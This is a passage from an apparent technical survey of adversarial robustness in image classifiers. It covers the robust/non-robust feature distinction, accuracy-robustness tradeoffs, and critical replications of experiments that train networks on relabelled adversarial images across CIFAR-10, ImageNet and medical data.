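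| Radius ε | Robust usefulness of the weak average | Robust usefulness of its sign | Robust accuracy of its sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.949 | 0.997 | 99.9% |
| 0.0015 | 0.901 | 0.996 | 99.8% |
| 0.0136 | 0.519 | 0.899 | 94.9% |
| 0.02 | 0.316 | 0.683 | 84.1% |
| 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.06 | −0.949 | −0.997 | 0.1% |

Without an adversary, the weak average is more useful than the sign of x₁. Its usefulness falls below that of the sign near ε = 0.0015, but its robust accuracy falls below the sign's only near ε = 0.0136, a radius about nine times as large. The radii differ because the adversary lowers the weak average's value on every input, which always reduces usefulness but reduces accuracy only when the value changes sign. A typical value is three within-class standard deviations from zero. At ε = 0.0015, the adversary removes 5% of the average's mean value but changes its sign on fewer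 than 0.1% of inputs.

The sign of x₁, by contrast, loses no usefulness until the allowed perturbation is large enough for the adversary to reverse it. The discrepancy disappears when we compare it with the sign of the weak average, which also takes only the values ±1. The two features then switch order at a perturbation of 0.0136 in both usefulness and accuracy.

The same effect appears when the feature is x₁ itself instead of its sign. The two are identical on unperturbed data, but x₁ is linear, so its robust usefulness is 0.9 − ε. At ε = 0.95 this is −0.05, so x₁ counts as non-robust, although its sign is still right on 95% of inputs under every permitted perturbation.

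### A limit on accuracy and robustness together

At ε = 0.03, the adversary can shift every weak coordinate so that its mean is zero in both classes. The weak coordinates then contain no information about the label, and no classifier can exceed the 95% robust accuracy that x₁ provides. At ε = 0.06, the adversary can subtract 0.06·y from each weak coordinate. The weak coordinates of an input from class +1 then have a mean of −0.03, the same as those of an unperturbed input from class −1.

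From this second attack, Tsipras and colleagues derive a limit that applies to every classifier, linear or not. If the standard accuracy is at least 1 − e, the robust accuracy at any ℓ∞ radius of 2η or more is at most

e · p / (1 − p).

With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% standard accuracy can have at most 76%.

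The factor of 19 is easiest to see in a classifier that weighs x₁ against the weak coordinates. Together, the weak coordinates almost always identify the class of an unperturbed input. Suppose the classifier follows x₁ in a share q of the cases where the two disagree. On unperturbed data, they disagree on the 5% of inputs where x₁ is wrong, so the standard error is 0.05q. Under the attack, the weak coordinates indicate the wrong class, so they disagree with x₁ on the 95% of inputs where x₁ is right. The robust accuracy is therefore 0.95q, which is 19 times the standard error. Standard and robust accuracy are 99% and 19% at q = 0.2, 96% and 76% at q = 0.8, and both 95% at q = 1.

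The full proof covers classifiers with any probability of predicting +1 for each combination of the sign of x₁ and the class that the weak coordinates resemble. It requires only that p is at least one half. The attack is the same for every classifier, so the adversary does not need to know which one is in use. More training data would not help, because the limit follows from the distribution.

The theorem does not cover radii below 2η, where the conflict can disappear. At ε = 0.01, the sign of the weak average has 97.7% robust accuracy and 99.9% standard accuracy, and beats the sign of x₁ on both.

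### The radius as a threshold on correlations

Under an ℓ∞ attack, a linear classifier with weights w loses ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If each weight has the same sign as its coordinate's correlation with the label, the average worst-case value of the label times the classifier's total, leaving out the bias, is

Σ |w_i| · ( |E[y·x_i]| − ε ).

Putting weight on coordinate i raises this value only if |E[y·x_i]| exceeds ε. When the classes are equally common, |E[y·x_i]| is also the critical radius of that coordinate (with the coordinate's sign reversed if E[y·x_i] is negative). A classifier trained against an adversary of radius ε should therefore ignore coordinates whose critical radius is below ε. Tsipras and colleagues offer this as a rough expectation, because actual training losses are not linear in the total.

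Whether a coordinate passes the threshold depends on its standard deviation as well as its usefulness. Suppose two pixels both have a usefulness of 0.6, but their standard deviations are 0.4 and 0.2. Their critical radii are then 0.24 and 0.12, so at ε = 0.2 only the first passes.

Tsipras and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten 5s and 7s from MNIST, with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.2. The cut-off in the adversarially trained classifier's weights, described in the previous section, depended on this radius. On the training images, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 13.69% to 76.05% and lowered standard accuracy from 98.38% to 94.05%. The test figures for the adversarially trained classifier, 74.65% robust accuracy and 70.05% standard accuracy, contain an error, since robust accuracy cannot exceed standard accuracy when the adversary may leave an image unchanged. Standard training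 on only a few strongly correlated pixels gave a more robust classifier than adversarial training did.

Some of the weak correlations a standard classifier uses may be accidents of the training sample. In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, or 1% of the total. Similarly, a pixel unrelated to the label can show a correlation of about 0.01 in 10,000 images. Standard training gives such a pixel some weight, but a threshold of 0.2 excludes it.

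In the model of *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, the exact threshold disappears when the adversary is limited in ℓ2, the coordinates have equal variance and the classes are equally common. The adversary then lowers the classifier's score by ε times the length of the weight vector w, regardless of its direction. The best direction is the same for every ε, so the most accurate classifier is also the most robust. If one class is more common, the best boundary moves as ε grows, and no single classifier is both the most accurate and the most robust.

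With three classes along a line, a large enough perturbation radius ε can make it best never to predict the middle class. If the interval where a classifier predicts that class is narrower than 2ε, the adversary can push every input out of it, so the interval adds no robust accuracy. The best classifier that divides the line into intervals therefore either makes the middle interval wider than 2ε or leaves it out.

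Ilyas and colleagues study two normally distributed classes under an ℓ2 adversary. The classes share a covariance matrix, which describes how much the data vary in each direction, and the model has to learn it. They find that as ε grows, the learned class means stay the same but the learned covariance blends with the identity matrix, so the classifier gradually relies less on directions in which the data vary little.

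### Robustness curves for classifiers

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) defines a classifier's robustness curve as its robust error at each radius. For a feature with values ±1, this curve is the usefulness curve turned upside down and rescaled. The paper's first examples include the two classifiers from the toy model, one that follows x₁ and one that follows the weak average.

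They prove that changing the norm only stretches or compresses the robustness curve of a linear classifier. The factor is a ratio of dual norms of the classifier's weights, so it can differ between classifiers. Going from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 leaves the curve for x₁ unchanged, because only one coordinate has nonzero weight. For the weak average with 10,000 coordinates, the dual norm falls from 1 to 0.01, which stretches the curve by a factor of 100 and moves the critical radius from 0.03 to 3.

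Against an ℓ2 adversary, the weak average has higher robust accuracy than x₁ at every radius. The adversary can reverse the sign of x₁ at any radius above 1, and at radius 1 the weak average still has a robust accuracy of about 97.7%. The attack behind the theorem moves 10,000 coordinates by 0.06 each, which gives it an ℓ2 length of 6. The names "robust" and "non-robust" in this model therefore depend on the choice of an ℓ∞ adversary.

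For a classifier with a curved boundary, the norm can also change the shape of the robustness curve. Göpfert and colleagues placed points on both sides of a parabola, all at an ℓ2 distance of 1 from it, so the ℓ2 robustness curve jumps from 0 to 1 at radius 1. The points' ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distances from the parabola vary, so the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ curves rise over a range of radii.

The robust error curves of two classifiers can cross any number of times as the radius grows. Risse and colleagues prove that, for any two finite lists of positive radii with no radius in common, some data distribution and pair of classifiers exist for which the first classifier has lower robust error at every radius on one list and higher robust error at every radius on the other. They also found crossings in small CIFAR-10 networks, where adversarial training gave the lowest robust error of four robust training methods at an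 ℓ∞ radius of 1/255 and the highest at 8/255. Yet 12 of the 22 robustness papers they reviewed from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020 reported results at only one radius.

Rankings still depend on the radius in more recent work. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) measured curves for 30 robust networks, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet. Seventeen of the CIFAR-10 networks moved at least five places in the ranking as the ℓ2 radius changed, and all ten ImageNet networks moved at least two as the ℓ∞ radius changed.

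To avoid choosing a radius, Scionis and colleagues rank networks by the area under the curve of robust accuracy. When measured out to the radius where the curve reaches zero, this area is the average distance from an input to the nearest mistake. Two networks can have the same area even if one withstands small perturbations better and the other large ones, so they advise users to also check the part of the curve that matters for their application.

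## Do real image data sets contain useful features that are not robust?

Taken literally, the definitions imply that real image data sets contain useful features that are not robust, and no new experiment is needed to show this. An ordinary two-class network's output is itself a feature, and if the network has high standard accuracy and almost no robust accuracy, that feature is useful and non-robust.

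This leaves open why the network is vulnerable. Its accuracy might come entirely from robust patterns, such as ears and wheels, while it also reacts strongly to faint patterns unrelated to the class. Or the faint patterns might also help predict the class of new images. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, call these possibilities "World 1" and "World 2". To tell them apart, Ilyas and colleagues altered the training images so that, ideally, only certain features still predicted the label. They then trained a new network on the altered images and measured its accuracy on the original test images.

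### Images rebuilt from a network's last layer

One experiment tries to keep only the features that a chosen network C uses. These are the units of its last hidden layer, written F_C. The new data set should meet the condition

E_new[ y·f(x) ] = E_original[ y·f(x) ] if f is in F_C, and 0 otherwise.

In other words, the network's own features should be as useful as before, and all other features should be useless.

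To approximate this, Ilyas and colleagues pair each training image x, labeled y, with a second training image chosen at random. They adjust the second image's pixels until the last hidden layer of C gives nearly the same values for it as for x, then store the result with the label y. On CIFAR-10, they take 1,000 gradient steps to reduce the ℓ2 distance between the two lists of values. Because they choose the second image without regard to y, whatever remains of it should not correlate with the label.

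This procedure gives the *robustified* data set when C is an adversarially trained network and the *non-robust* data set when C is an ordinary one. Images in the non-robust set look more like the random starting images than the images they replace, so most of their labels seem wrong. Both networks were ResNet-50s, a common image classifier design, and the adversarial training used an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. The table gives accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test images.

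| Training method and data | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 radius 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, non-robust set | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Standard, robustified set | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |

Standard training on the robustified set produced a network with 48% robust accuracy at radius 0.25, compared with 4% for standard training on the original images. Only the data had changed, so vulnerability to perturbations must depend partly on the data. Training on the non-robust set gave 88% standard accuracy, although most of its labels look wrong to a person. Networks with other architectures gave the same results, which makes it unlikely that the images merely encode the weights of the first network.

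Training on the robustified set still produces a much less robust network than adversarial training does. Part of the gap arises because robustness carries over poorly to new images. At radius 0.25, the network has 77% robust accuracy on its training images and 62% on robustified versions of the test images. The rest arises because the original test images differ from the robustified ones, which lowers robust accuracy to 48%.

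The condition on the new data set can't hold exactly, because if two features in F_C are useful, their sum, rescaled to variance one, is also useful but usually not in F_C. Ilyas and colleagues also cannot check that the features outside F_C are useless, because they have no access to them. They assume that matching the last layer does not change the random starting image's other features. Apart from keeping pixel values valid, they put no limit on how much an image may change. The label "non-robust" therefore depends on which network they used and how the images look, not on a perturbation radius.

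### Relabelled adversarial examples

The second experiment does limit the perturbation to a fixed radius. Ilyas and colleagues train an ordinary network, choose a target class t for each training image, and search within that radius for the perturbation that makes the network most confident in t. On CIFAR-10, the search takes 100 steps within an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. They then store the perturbed image with t as its label. The image looks unchanged, so to a person the label is usually wrong.

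In D_rand, the target class is random. In D_det, it is the next class in the list, with the last class wrapping round to the first, so every picture of a given class gets the same wrong label. The table shows how each kind of feature should correlate with the new labels.

| Feature on the original data | Correlation in D_rand | Correlation in D_det |
|---|---|---|
| Useful non-robust | Positive | Positive |
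| Robust | About zero | Negative |
| Not useful | About zero | Any value |

A feature that is useless on the original data may correlate with the labels in D_det, but that correlation cannot help a classifier on the original test images.

Ilyas and colleagues ran the experiment on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broader ones, such as dogs, birds and insects. They used an ℓ2 radius of 3 for Restricted ImageNet. They trained new networks in the ordinary way and tested them on the original images.

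| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| D_rand | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| D_det | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing gives 10% on CIFAR-10, so the networks trained on the two altered sets both learned a good deal about the real classes. In World 1, the perturbations would change only patterns that don't help classify new images, so a network that learned those patterns would do no better than chance.

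The ImageNet column is harder to interpret because 118 of the 203 original classes are dogs. If the test set has the same number of images from each original class, a network that always answered "dog" would be right 58% of the time. But the label frequencies in the altered sets would not lead a network to do this, because each label is equally common when targets are random, and in D_det the dog pictures carry the label of another class.

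### Why D_det is the stronger test

With two classes, the definition of a robustly useful feature implies that it correlates negatively with the new labels in D_det. The new label is always −y, so the average of the new label times f(x+δ) is minus the average of y·f(x+δ). The average of y·f(x+δ) is at least the robust usefulness of f. So if f is γ-robustly useful at the radius used to make the data set, its correlation with the new labels is at most −γ, whatever the perturbations are. A network that relies on f will learn to use it with the wrong sign and do worse on the original test images.

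D_rand offers no such guarantee. In their published reply to critics, Engstrom and colleagues describe a feature f that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that an adversary can move by 0.1. Assigning labels at random makes f's correlation with the label zero, but perturbing each image towards its new label raises it to 0.1. A classifier that learns this weak correlation will give f a positive weight, and will then classify every unperturbed cat and dog correctly. In D_det, the same perturbation only raises the correlation from −1 to −0.9.

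With ten classes, the argument for D_det is less tight. In the usual order of the CIFAR-10 classes, an animal or vehicle class is usually followed by another of the same kind. A robust feature that separates animals from vehicles therefore still indicates the correct group for the new label in eight of the ten classes. This feature cannot explain the result by itself, because a classifier that only separated the six animal classes from the four vehicle classes would be right at most 20% of the time. But it could still help a network that tells the individual animals apart by non-robust features.

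Two further tests suggest that the network trained on D_det relied mainly on non-robust features. If it had relied on robust ones, it would have learned to answer with the next class, labelling a bird as a cat, for example. Ilyas and colleagues relabelled the test images by this rule and found that the network's answers matched 16.2% of the shifted labels, against 43.7% of the true ones. They also built a version of D_det with perturbations computed for an adversarially trained network, which should leave non-robust features largely uncorrelated with the new label. A network trained on this version had 5.8% accuracy on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones. It had learned the shifted rule, which is consistent with the definitions when robust features are the best signal available.

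The result also holds on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, where the network trained on D_rand reached 55% accuracy and the one trained on D_det reached 44%. It is therefore unlikely to be an accident of the much-used CIFAR-10 test images. Ilyas and colleagues report accuracy at the end of training, not at its best point, because selecting that point fairly would have required correctly labelled images, which the experiment withholds.

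Like the robustified set, D_rand and D_det only approximate their conditions, because nobody has a list of all the robust and non-robust features of CIFAR-10 photographs. Ilyas and colleagues use trained networks instead. An attack on one network changes the non-robust features that network uses and may miss others. The accuracies therefore show that some useful non-robust features exist, but do not measure how much information all of them contain together.

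### How much do robust features contribute to D_rand?

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured the problem with random labels. Goh trained a robust linear model on CIFAR-10 and used its ten weighted sums of pixel values, one per class, as features. Because these features are linear, their robustness at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25 can be calculated exactly. Goh then trained one linear classifier on D_rand and another on D_det, using only these ten features.

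The classifier trained on D_rand reached 23.5% accuracy on the original test images, well above chance, so robust features had leaked into D_rand. The classifier trained on D_det reached 6.81%, below chance, so the robust features in D_det pointed to the wrong labels on balance.

Goh describes these results as 23.5% "out of 88%" and 6.81% out of 44%. The 44% is the CIFAR-10 accuracy for D_det, but the 88% matches only the Restricted ImageNet accuracy for D_rand. Goh's features and test images came from CIFAR-10, so the 23.5% should be compared with the CIFAR-10 accuracy for D_rand, which is 63.3%. The ten features then recover 13.5 of the 53.3 percentage points above chance, or about a quarter. Using 88% would reduce their share to about a sixth.

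Goh calls 23.5% a weak lower bound because nonlinear robust features might leak more. But the perturbations in D_rand have a radius of 0.5, twice the radius at which Goh certified the features. Some of the ten features may not be robust at 0.5, in which case their signal would not count as leakage at that radius. The result also shows only what a classifier could learn from these features, not whether a deep network trained on D_rand uses them.

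The experiments of Ilyas and colleagues contain a second sign of leakage. When they computed the perturbations for D_rand with an adversarially trained network, a new network still reached 25.2% accuracy. These perturbations mostly act on robust features, so the same weak correlation probably accounts for much of the accuracy.

In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues accept that robust features can leak into D_rand and say this was one of the main reasons they created D_det. They say D_rand still shows that attacks alter predictive features and that networks can learn from labels that look wrong to people, but they base the claim that non-robust features suffice for generalisation on D_det.

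*On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) reports a similar check for universal perturbations, where a single pattern is added to many images. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, classifiers built on the fixed features of a robust network reached 22.3% accuracy, compared with 36.9% for those built on the features of an ordinary network. Robust features leaked here too, but they could not account for all of the signal.

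### Could the new network simply be copying the old one?

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that the perturbations are unnecessary. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, reaching 63.1% test accuracy. He then labelled the training images with the network's predictions and kept only the 18,768 images it misclassified. A new network trained on these unperturbed, mislabelled images reached 49.7% accuracy on the original test set, compared with 43.7% for a network trained on D_det.

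The labels came from a trained network, so they contain information about what it had learned. Wallace regards training on them as a form of distillation, in which one model is trained to imitate another. In a more extreme case, he used a network trained on handwritten digits to label photographs of clothing. A new network trained only on the clothing, with labels such as "8" for a dress, then classified 91% of real digits correctly.

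Engstrom and colleagues reply that they do claim to have distilled features, and that a new network can do well on fresh test images only if whatever it copies from the first network is useful on them. They add that Nakkiran built a set of relabelled adversarial examples that fool the first network equally well, but from which a new network learns almost nothing, and that imitation alone would not explain this difference.

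Wallace's result shows that a network can learn useful robust features from a training set whose labels are all wrong. A picture that a half-trained network mistakes for a frog may have a green background, which is common in real frog pictures. Selecting the network's mistakes collects such pictures. D_rand and D_det avoid this selection because the target class does not depend on the picture in D_rand and depends only on the picture's true class in D_det. High accuracy after training on wrong labels is therefore weak evidence for non-robust features unless the experimenter also controls how the robust features correlate with those labels.

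### Repetitions of the 2019 experiments

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (January 2026), Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the 2019 experiments. Their CIFAR-10 networks reached 62.0% accuracy after training on D_rand, close to the original figure, and 33.4% after training on D_det, ten points below the original but still more than three times chance. The robustified set did much worse under strong attack than it had in 2019, but they measured robust accuracy with an ℓ∞ limit, where the 2019 experiments had used ℓ2.

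| Training method and data | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ radius 3/255 | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial, original images | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |
| Standard, non-robust set | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| Standard, robustified set | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |

The robustified set still gives a large advantage over the original images at 3/255, but almost none at 8/255, the usual radius for CIFAR-10. This is compatible with the 2019 results, because an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 permits perturbations well beyond the ℓ2 radii in the earlier table. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the network trained on the robustified set kept 12.7% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 4.0% for standard training on the original images and 63.2% for adversarial training.

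Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, found that networks trained on the robustified set are less robust than they seem. The gradient of these networks' loss with respect to the input nearly vanishes, so an attack that follows the gradient fails to find a harmful perturbation even where one exists. Attacks designed to avoid this problem succeed once the radius is large enough. Ilyas and colleagues had tried up to 2,500 attack steps and a second loss function, but both of their attacks follow gradients. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found a similar weakness in networks that learn from robust features without labels.

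Crawford and colleagues argue that the network trained on the robustified set does not use robust features, rather than that robust features are not enough to make a network robust. Using a measure based on whether a perturbation also affects separately trained networks, they found that most successful attacks on the network at 8/255 manipulate predictive features. They also used this network to build another data set by matching its last hidden layer as before. The new images looked like their random starting images, just as in the non-robust set.

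This is unsurprising given the definitions. A feature's usefulness depends on its values on the training images, while its robust usefulness depends on its values at all the points around them. Two functions can agree on every image in the robustified set and differ sharply a short distance away. Standard training uses only the images, so it does not favour the function that is stable around them. The robustified set is therefore good evidence that the data affect robustness, but it does not isolate robust features as its defining condition requires.

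### Biomedical images

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues applied the D_rand procedure to medical images in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, published in April 2026. They used five data sets from MedMNIST: PathMNIST (tissue samples), PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays), OctMNIST (retinal scans), OrganSMNIST (CT slices) and BreastMNIST (ultrasound). For each, they trained a network on images of 32 by 32 pixels, took the training images it classified correctly, perturbed them towards random classes within an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, and trained a new network on the resulting data set. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the per-class accuracies.

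The new networks did well above chance on all five original test sets. They reached 59.24% on PathMNIST, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST, where guessing gives 50%. A strong set of attacks at 4/255 reduced their accuracy to almost zero. These direct measurements show that what the networks learned was useful but not robust.

Mouton and colleagues conclude that the networks must be using only non-robust features. Their experiment does not quite establish this, because random targets allow the leakage that Goh found, and they report no counterpart to D_det or to Goh's check. The near-zero robust accuracy does not rule out leakage either, since a network can combine a robust feature with non-robust ones and still fail under attack.

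When the experiment was repeated with a larger radius, 8/255, the accuracy of the networks trained on relabelled images rose slightly on some data sets and fell by more on others, but stayed well above chance. Adversarially trained networks did slightly worse at this radius on all five data sets.

Adversarial training at 4/255 lowered balanced accuracy from 88.55% to 76.08% on PathMNIST and from 82.90% to 72.60% on OctMNIST. But adversarially trained networks did better than ordinary ones when Mouton and colleagues altered the test images with blur, noise, contrast changes and similar corruptions. They averaged 45.78% on PathMNIST and 60.90% on OctMNIST, compared with 24.89% and 27.72% for ordinary networks. The networks trained on relabelled images fell to just above chance on every data set except PneumoniaMNIST.

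The definitions do not predict this result, because they concern only the worst perturbation within a small radius. Blur is not chosen by an adversary and can move an image outside that radius. Mouton and colleagues attribute the drop to non-robust features, but adversarial training may also change a network in other ways. They did not train any network on corrupted images, and doing so might have narrowed the gap.

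### Telling drones from everything else

Lau, Wang and colleagues found no consistent benefit from non-robust features in one-class classification, where a model must recognise one kind of object and reject everything else (*Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification*, 2024). They trained small classifiers to pick out drones, gave images random labels, perturbed the images towards those labels, and trained new classifiers on the results. Each classifier had a fixed network, already trained on ImageNet, and a small trainable part on top.

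With an ℓ∞ radius of 0.25, classifiers based on MobileNetV3 and ResNet18 scored almost perfectly on new images that had been relabelled and perturbed in the same way, while one based on EfficientNetB0 scored no better than chance. Lau and colleagues conclude that the non-robust features of MobileNetV3 and ResNet18 are useful for the task and that those of EfficientNetB0 are not.

Under the original definition, however, usefulness is a correlation on unperturbed data. A classifier may score highly on perturbed images only because it recognises a mark left by the attack. When the radius was 0.5, all three classifiers were close to chance overall on the original test images, including the two that had scored almost perfectly on perturbed images.

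Both radii are also far larger than usual. The smaller one, 0.25, is about eight times the customary 8/255. Lau and colleagues chose it because weaker attacks had little effect on their classifiers. They also tried 4/255, and the overall results on the original images improved. For example, when separating drones from birds, the ResNet18 classifier had an average precision of 0.496 after training on images perturbed at 4/255, and 0.224 after training at 0.5. Chance was 0.256, and ordinary training gave 0.975. So at 4/255, the radius closest to that of the other experiments, this classifier learned something useful from relabelled images, although leakage is again possible because the labels were random.

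## What changes in trained networks when the radius is varied?

If useful features came in two groups, one robust at every ordinary radius and the other at none, adversarial training would lower standard accuracy once, when the radius became large enough to exclude the non-robust group. Increasing the radius further would have little effect on accuracy. If critical radii are instead spread over a range, each increase should remove more features and lower accuracy a little more.

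### Standard accuracy at larger training radii

CIFAR-10 networks fit the second description better. *SORA* (2026), which presents a fast method of adversarial training, reports standard accuracy of 87.9% after training at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, 79.9% at 8/255, 72.2% at 12/255 and 67.7% at 16/255. Accuracy does not level off in this range, although some of the decline may be because larger perturbations make the training data harder to fit.

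A network may also fail to withstand attacks at the radius it was trained on. Another fast method in the same comparison had 83.9% standard accuracy at 16/255 but 8.9% accuracy under attack. Its high standard accuracy therefore doesn't show that robust features suffice at that radius.

Attacks with the same nominal radius can also differ in strength. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 45 small networks on MNIST with three attacks at five radii, plus three ordinary networks. The networks trained on one of the attacks lost the least accuracy to their own training attack, but their internal representations moved the most under attack. That attack was weak, and lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, while another attack at the same nominal radius lowered it by 23.2. When Ismalej and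 colleagues applied the stronger attack to all the networks at the largest radius, the training methods ranked in the same order by accuracy as by the stability of the representations.

### Test images rebuilt at different radii

Accuracy does not show which features a network has lost, so Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon studied the features directly in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*. They trained networks at ℓ2 radii from 0 to 1, then used each network to rebuild the test images with the method used to make the 2019 robustified set. Ideally, only that network's own features are useful in the rebuilt images.

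They tested four kinds of classifier on these images:

- a *standard* network
- a *robust* network, trained at radius 0.5
- a *zero-robust* network, trained on randomly relabelled adversarial images, as in D_rand
- a *negative-robust* network, trained on adversarial images relabelled by a fixed rule, as in D_det, so that robust features point to the wrong class

The next table gives their accuracy on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%. The radius given for rebuilt images is the training radius of the network that produced them.

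| Test images | Standard | Robust | Zero-robust | Negative-robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.1% | 86.5% | 46.8% | 21.9% |
| Rebuilt, radius 0 | 58.3% | 9.9% | 38.8% | 31.8% |
| Rebuilt, radius 1/16 | 79.9% | 18.2% | 23.3% | 11.1% |
| Rebuilt, radius 1/4 | 75.1% | 70.5% | 22.1% | 12.8% |
| Rebuilt, radius 1/2 | 69.2% | 86.5% | 23.4% | 14.3% |
| Rebuilt, radius 1 | 56.3% | 70.0% | 21.4% | 13.2% |

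They repeated the experiment with smaller networks on ImageNet-9, which has nine classes of animals.

| Test images | Standard | Robust | Zero-robust | Negative-robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.8% | 82.9% | 49.2% | 38.3% |
| Rebuilt, radius 0 | 51.9% | 44.1% | 24.8% | 25.4% |
| Rebuilt, radius 1/16 | 76.3% | 46.1% | 24.3% | 23.2% |
| Rebuilt, radius 1/4 | 63.4% | 49.0% | 24.6% | 21.8% |
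| Rebuilt, radius 1/2 | 54.6% | 51.7% | 28.6% | 24.4% |
| Rebuilt, radius 1 | 47.2% | 56.0% | 31.4% | 23.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the robust network recognises only 18.2% of the images rebuilt at radius 1/16, but 70.5% of those rebuilt at 1/4. A network trained at 1/16 must therefore rely heavily on features that a network trained at 1/2 ignores, even though both had adversarial training. Two other results are easier to explain if features drop out over a range of radii, although the jump from 18.2% to 70.5% alone could mark a boundary between two groups of features. The standard network's accuracy falls steadily from 79.9% at 1/16 to 56.3% at 1, and the robust network's ImageNet-9 results contain no jump.

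### Are non-robust features parts of robust ones?

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon designed the experiment to find out what non-robust features respond to. These features might respond to artefacts of the data set unrelated to the visible object, or to small parts of the patterns that robust features use. The researchers call the second kind *entangled* with robust features. For example, a robust feature might respond to the shape of a whole dog, and an entangled non-robust one to the texture of its nose.

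The zero-robust network reached 21% to 23% accuracy, about twice chance, on CIFAR-10 images rebuilt from a robust network at radii of 1/16 and above. If all non-robust features were artefacts, a network that relied on them should have failed on these images. The researchers concluded from this and the negative-robust results that standard networks learn many entangled features.

The leakage Goh found in D_rand could explain the zero-robust result on its own, since ten robust linear features were enough for 23.5% accuracy there.

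The negative-robust network is the control for leakage. Its robust features point to the wrong class, so it should score below chance unless entangled features help it. On CIFAR-10, it scored above chance at every radius, but only by 1.1 to 4.3 points on images rebuilt from adversarially trained networks. A robust feature that separates animals from vehicles could produce a gain of this size if the relabelling rule usually gives one animal the label of another, as in D_det.

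The smaller radii are also a weak test of entanglement. Suppose the relabelled training images had a radius of 0.5, as in the 2019 experiments. A feature with a critical radius of 0.2 is non-robust at 0.5 but robust at 1/16, so a network trained at 1/16 can use it and carry it into the rebuilt images. The negative-robust network could then recognise it there without entanglement. Only the images rebuilt at 1/2 and 1 avoid this problem, and the control reached 14.3% and 13.2% on those.

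These low scores do not refute the hypothesis either. The control's robust features bias it towards wrong answers, so its accuracy may understate how much the entangled features help. The control was also a poor classifier, with 21.9% accuracy on the original images, compared with 43.7% for the network that Ilyas and colleagues trained on D_det.

The control did better on ImageNet-9, scoring 22% to 25% on all the rebuilt images, compared with 11% for guessing evenly among the nine classes. But unequal class sizes may contribute to these scores. The nine classes are those of Restricted ImageNet, so dogs may make up 58% of the test images. If they do, a network that predicted "dog" 40% of the time, regardless of the picture, would get 23% from the dogs alone. The experiments make entanglement plausible but do not establish how common it is.

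### Slightly robust networks share the most features

The standard network classified CIFAR-10 images more accurately when they were rebuilt from a slightly robust network than when they were rebuilt from another standard network. Its accuracy peaked when the source network's training radius was 1/32 and was still 79.9% at 1/16, compared with 58.3% at radius 0. Similarly, the rate at which perturbations computed for one network also affected others peaked near 1/16. Two standard networks thus seem to have less in common than a standard network and a slightly robust one.

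Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, found the same pattern on ImageNet. They compared ResNet-50s trained at ten ℓ2 radii, from 0 to 5, with twelve other networks. They took pairs of images that each ResNet-50 represents similarly and measured how similarly the other networks represent them. The table shows results for four of the twelve networks, and the highest possible similarity is 1. ViT and CLIP are transformers, a different architecture from ResNet-50, and CLIP learned to match images with captions.

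| Other network | Radius 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.333 | 0.528 | 0.520 | 0.486 | 0.333 |
| EfficientNetB4 | 0.085 | 0.237 | 0.226 | 0.202 | 0.074 |
| ViT | 0.066 | 0.195 | 0.206 | 0.203 | 0.086 |
| CLIP | 0.529 | 0.585 | 0.606 | 0.613 | 0.566 |

Similarity peaked at a radius between 0.1 and 1 for all twelve networks. Springer and colleagues suggest that training at a larger radius makes the ResNet-50 ignore features that standard networks still use. This would follow if features have many different critical radii. But the researchers produced the image pairs by changing one image within a fixed limit, and a very robust network's representation of an image is harder to change. Some of the decline in similarity at large radii may therefore come from the measurement method.

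Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, explain the peak without sorting features into types. They argue that perturbations carry over better when the first network's loss is smooth and when the two networks' loss gradients point in similar directions. Adversarial training makes the loss smoother. Near an input where the loss is at a local minimum, a perturbation of ℓ2 length ε raises it by at most about

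½ · σ · ε²,

where σ is the largest curvature of the loss at that input. Training against the worst perturbation therefore penalises curvature, and the penalty grows with the square of the radius.

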